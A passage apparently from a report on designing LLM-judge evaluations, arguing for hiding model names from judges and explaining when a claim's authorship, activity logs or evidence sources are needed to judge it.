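Because of these drawbacks, it seems sensible to hide names in every evaluation and to choose judges from outside the companies under test. Rewording claims seems sensible only if checks show that style is affecting verdicts. Mahbub and Feng's two-word changes helped in cases where the judge had been wrong, but across all cases with one right answer, their effect on nine judges' accuracy ranged from −2.8 to +5.4 points.

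### When authorship is evidence

A judge can't check some claims without knowing who made them. "I was trained by Anthropic" is true if Claude writes it and false if GPT-6 Astra does. Whether "I ran the tests and they passed" is true depends on what that model did, so the judge needs its activity log. When models work in a team, the judge also needs to know who said what, so that it can tell an agent's own error from its report of a teammate's error.

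The definition of hallucination can also make authorship relevant. To apply the HalluLens definition, a judge has to know at least when the model's training data ends, because a claim that is consistent with one model's training data may be a hallucination when another model makes it.

Blinding should also hide who wrote the claim, but not who wrote the evidence. A judge checking a dosage against two web pages needs to know that one is a national medical guideline and the other an anonymous forum post.
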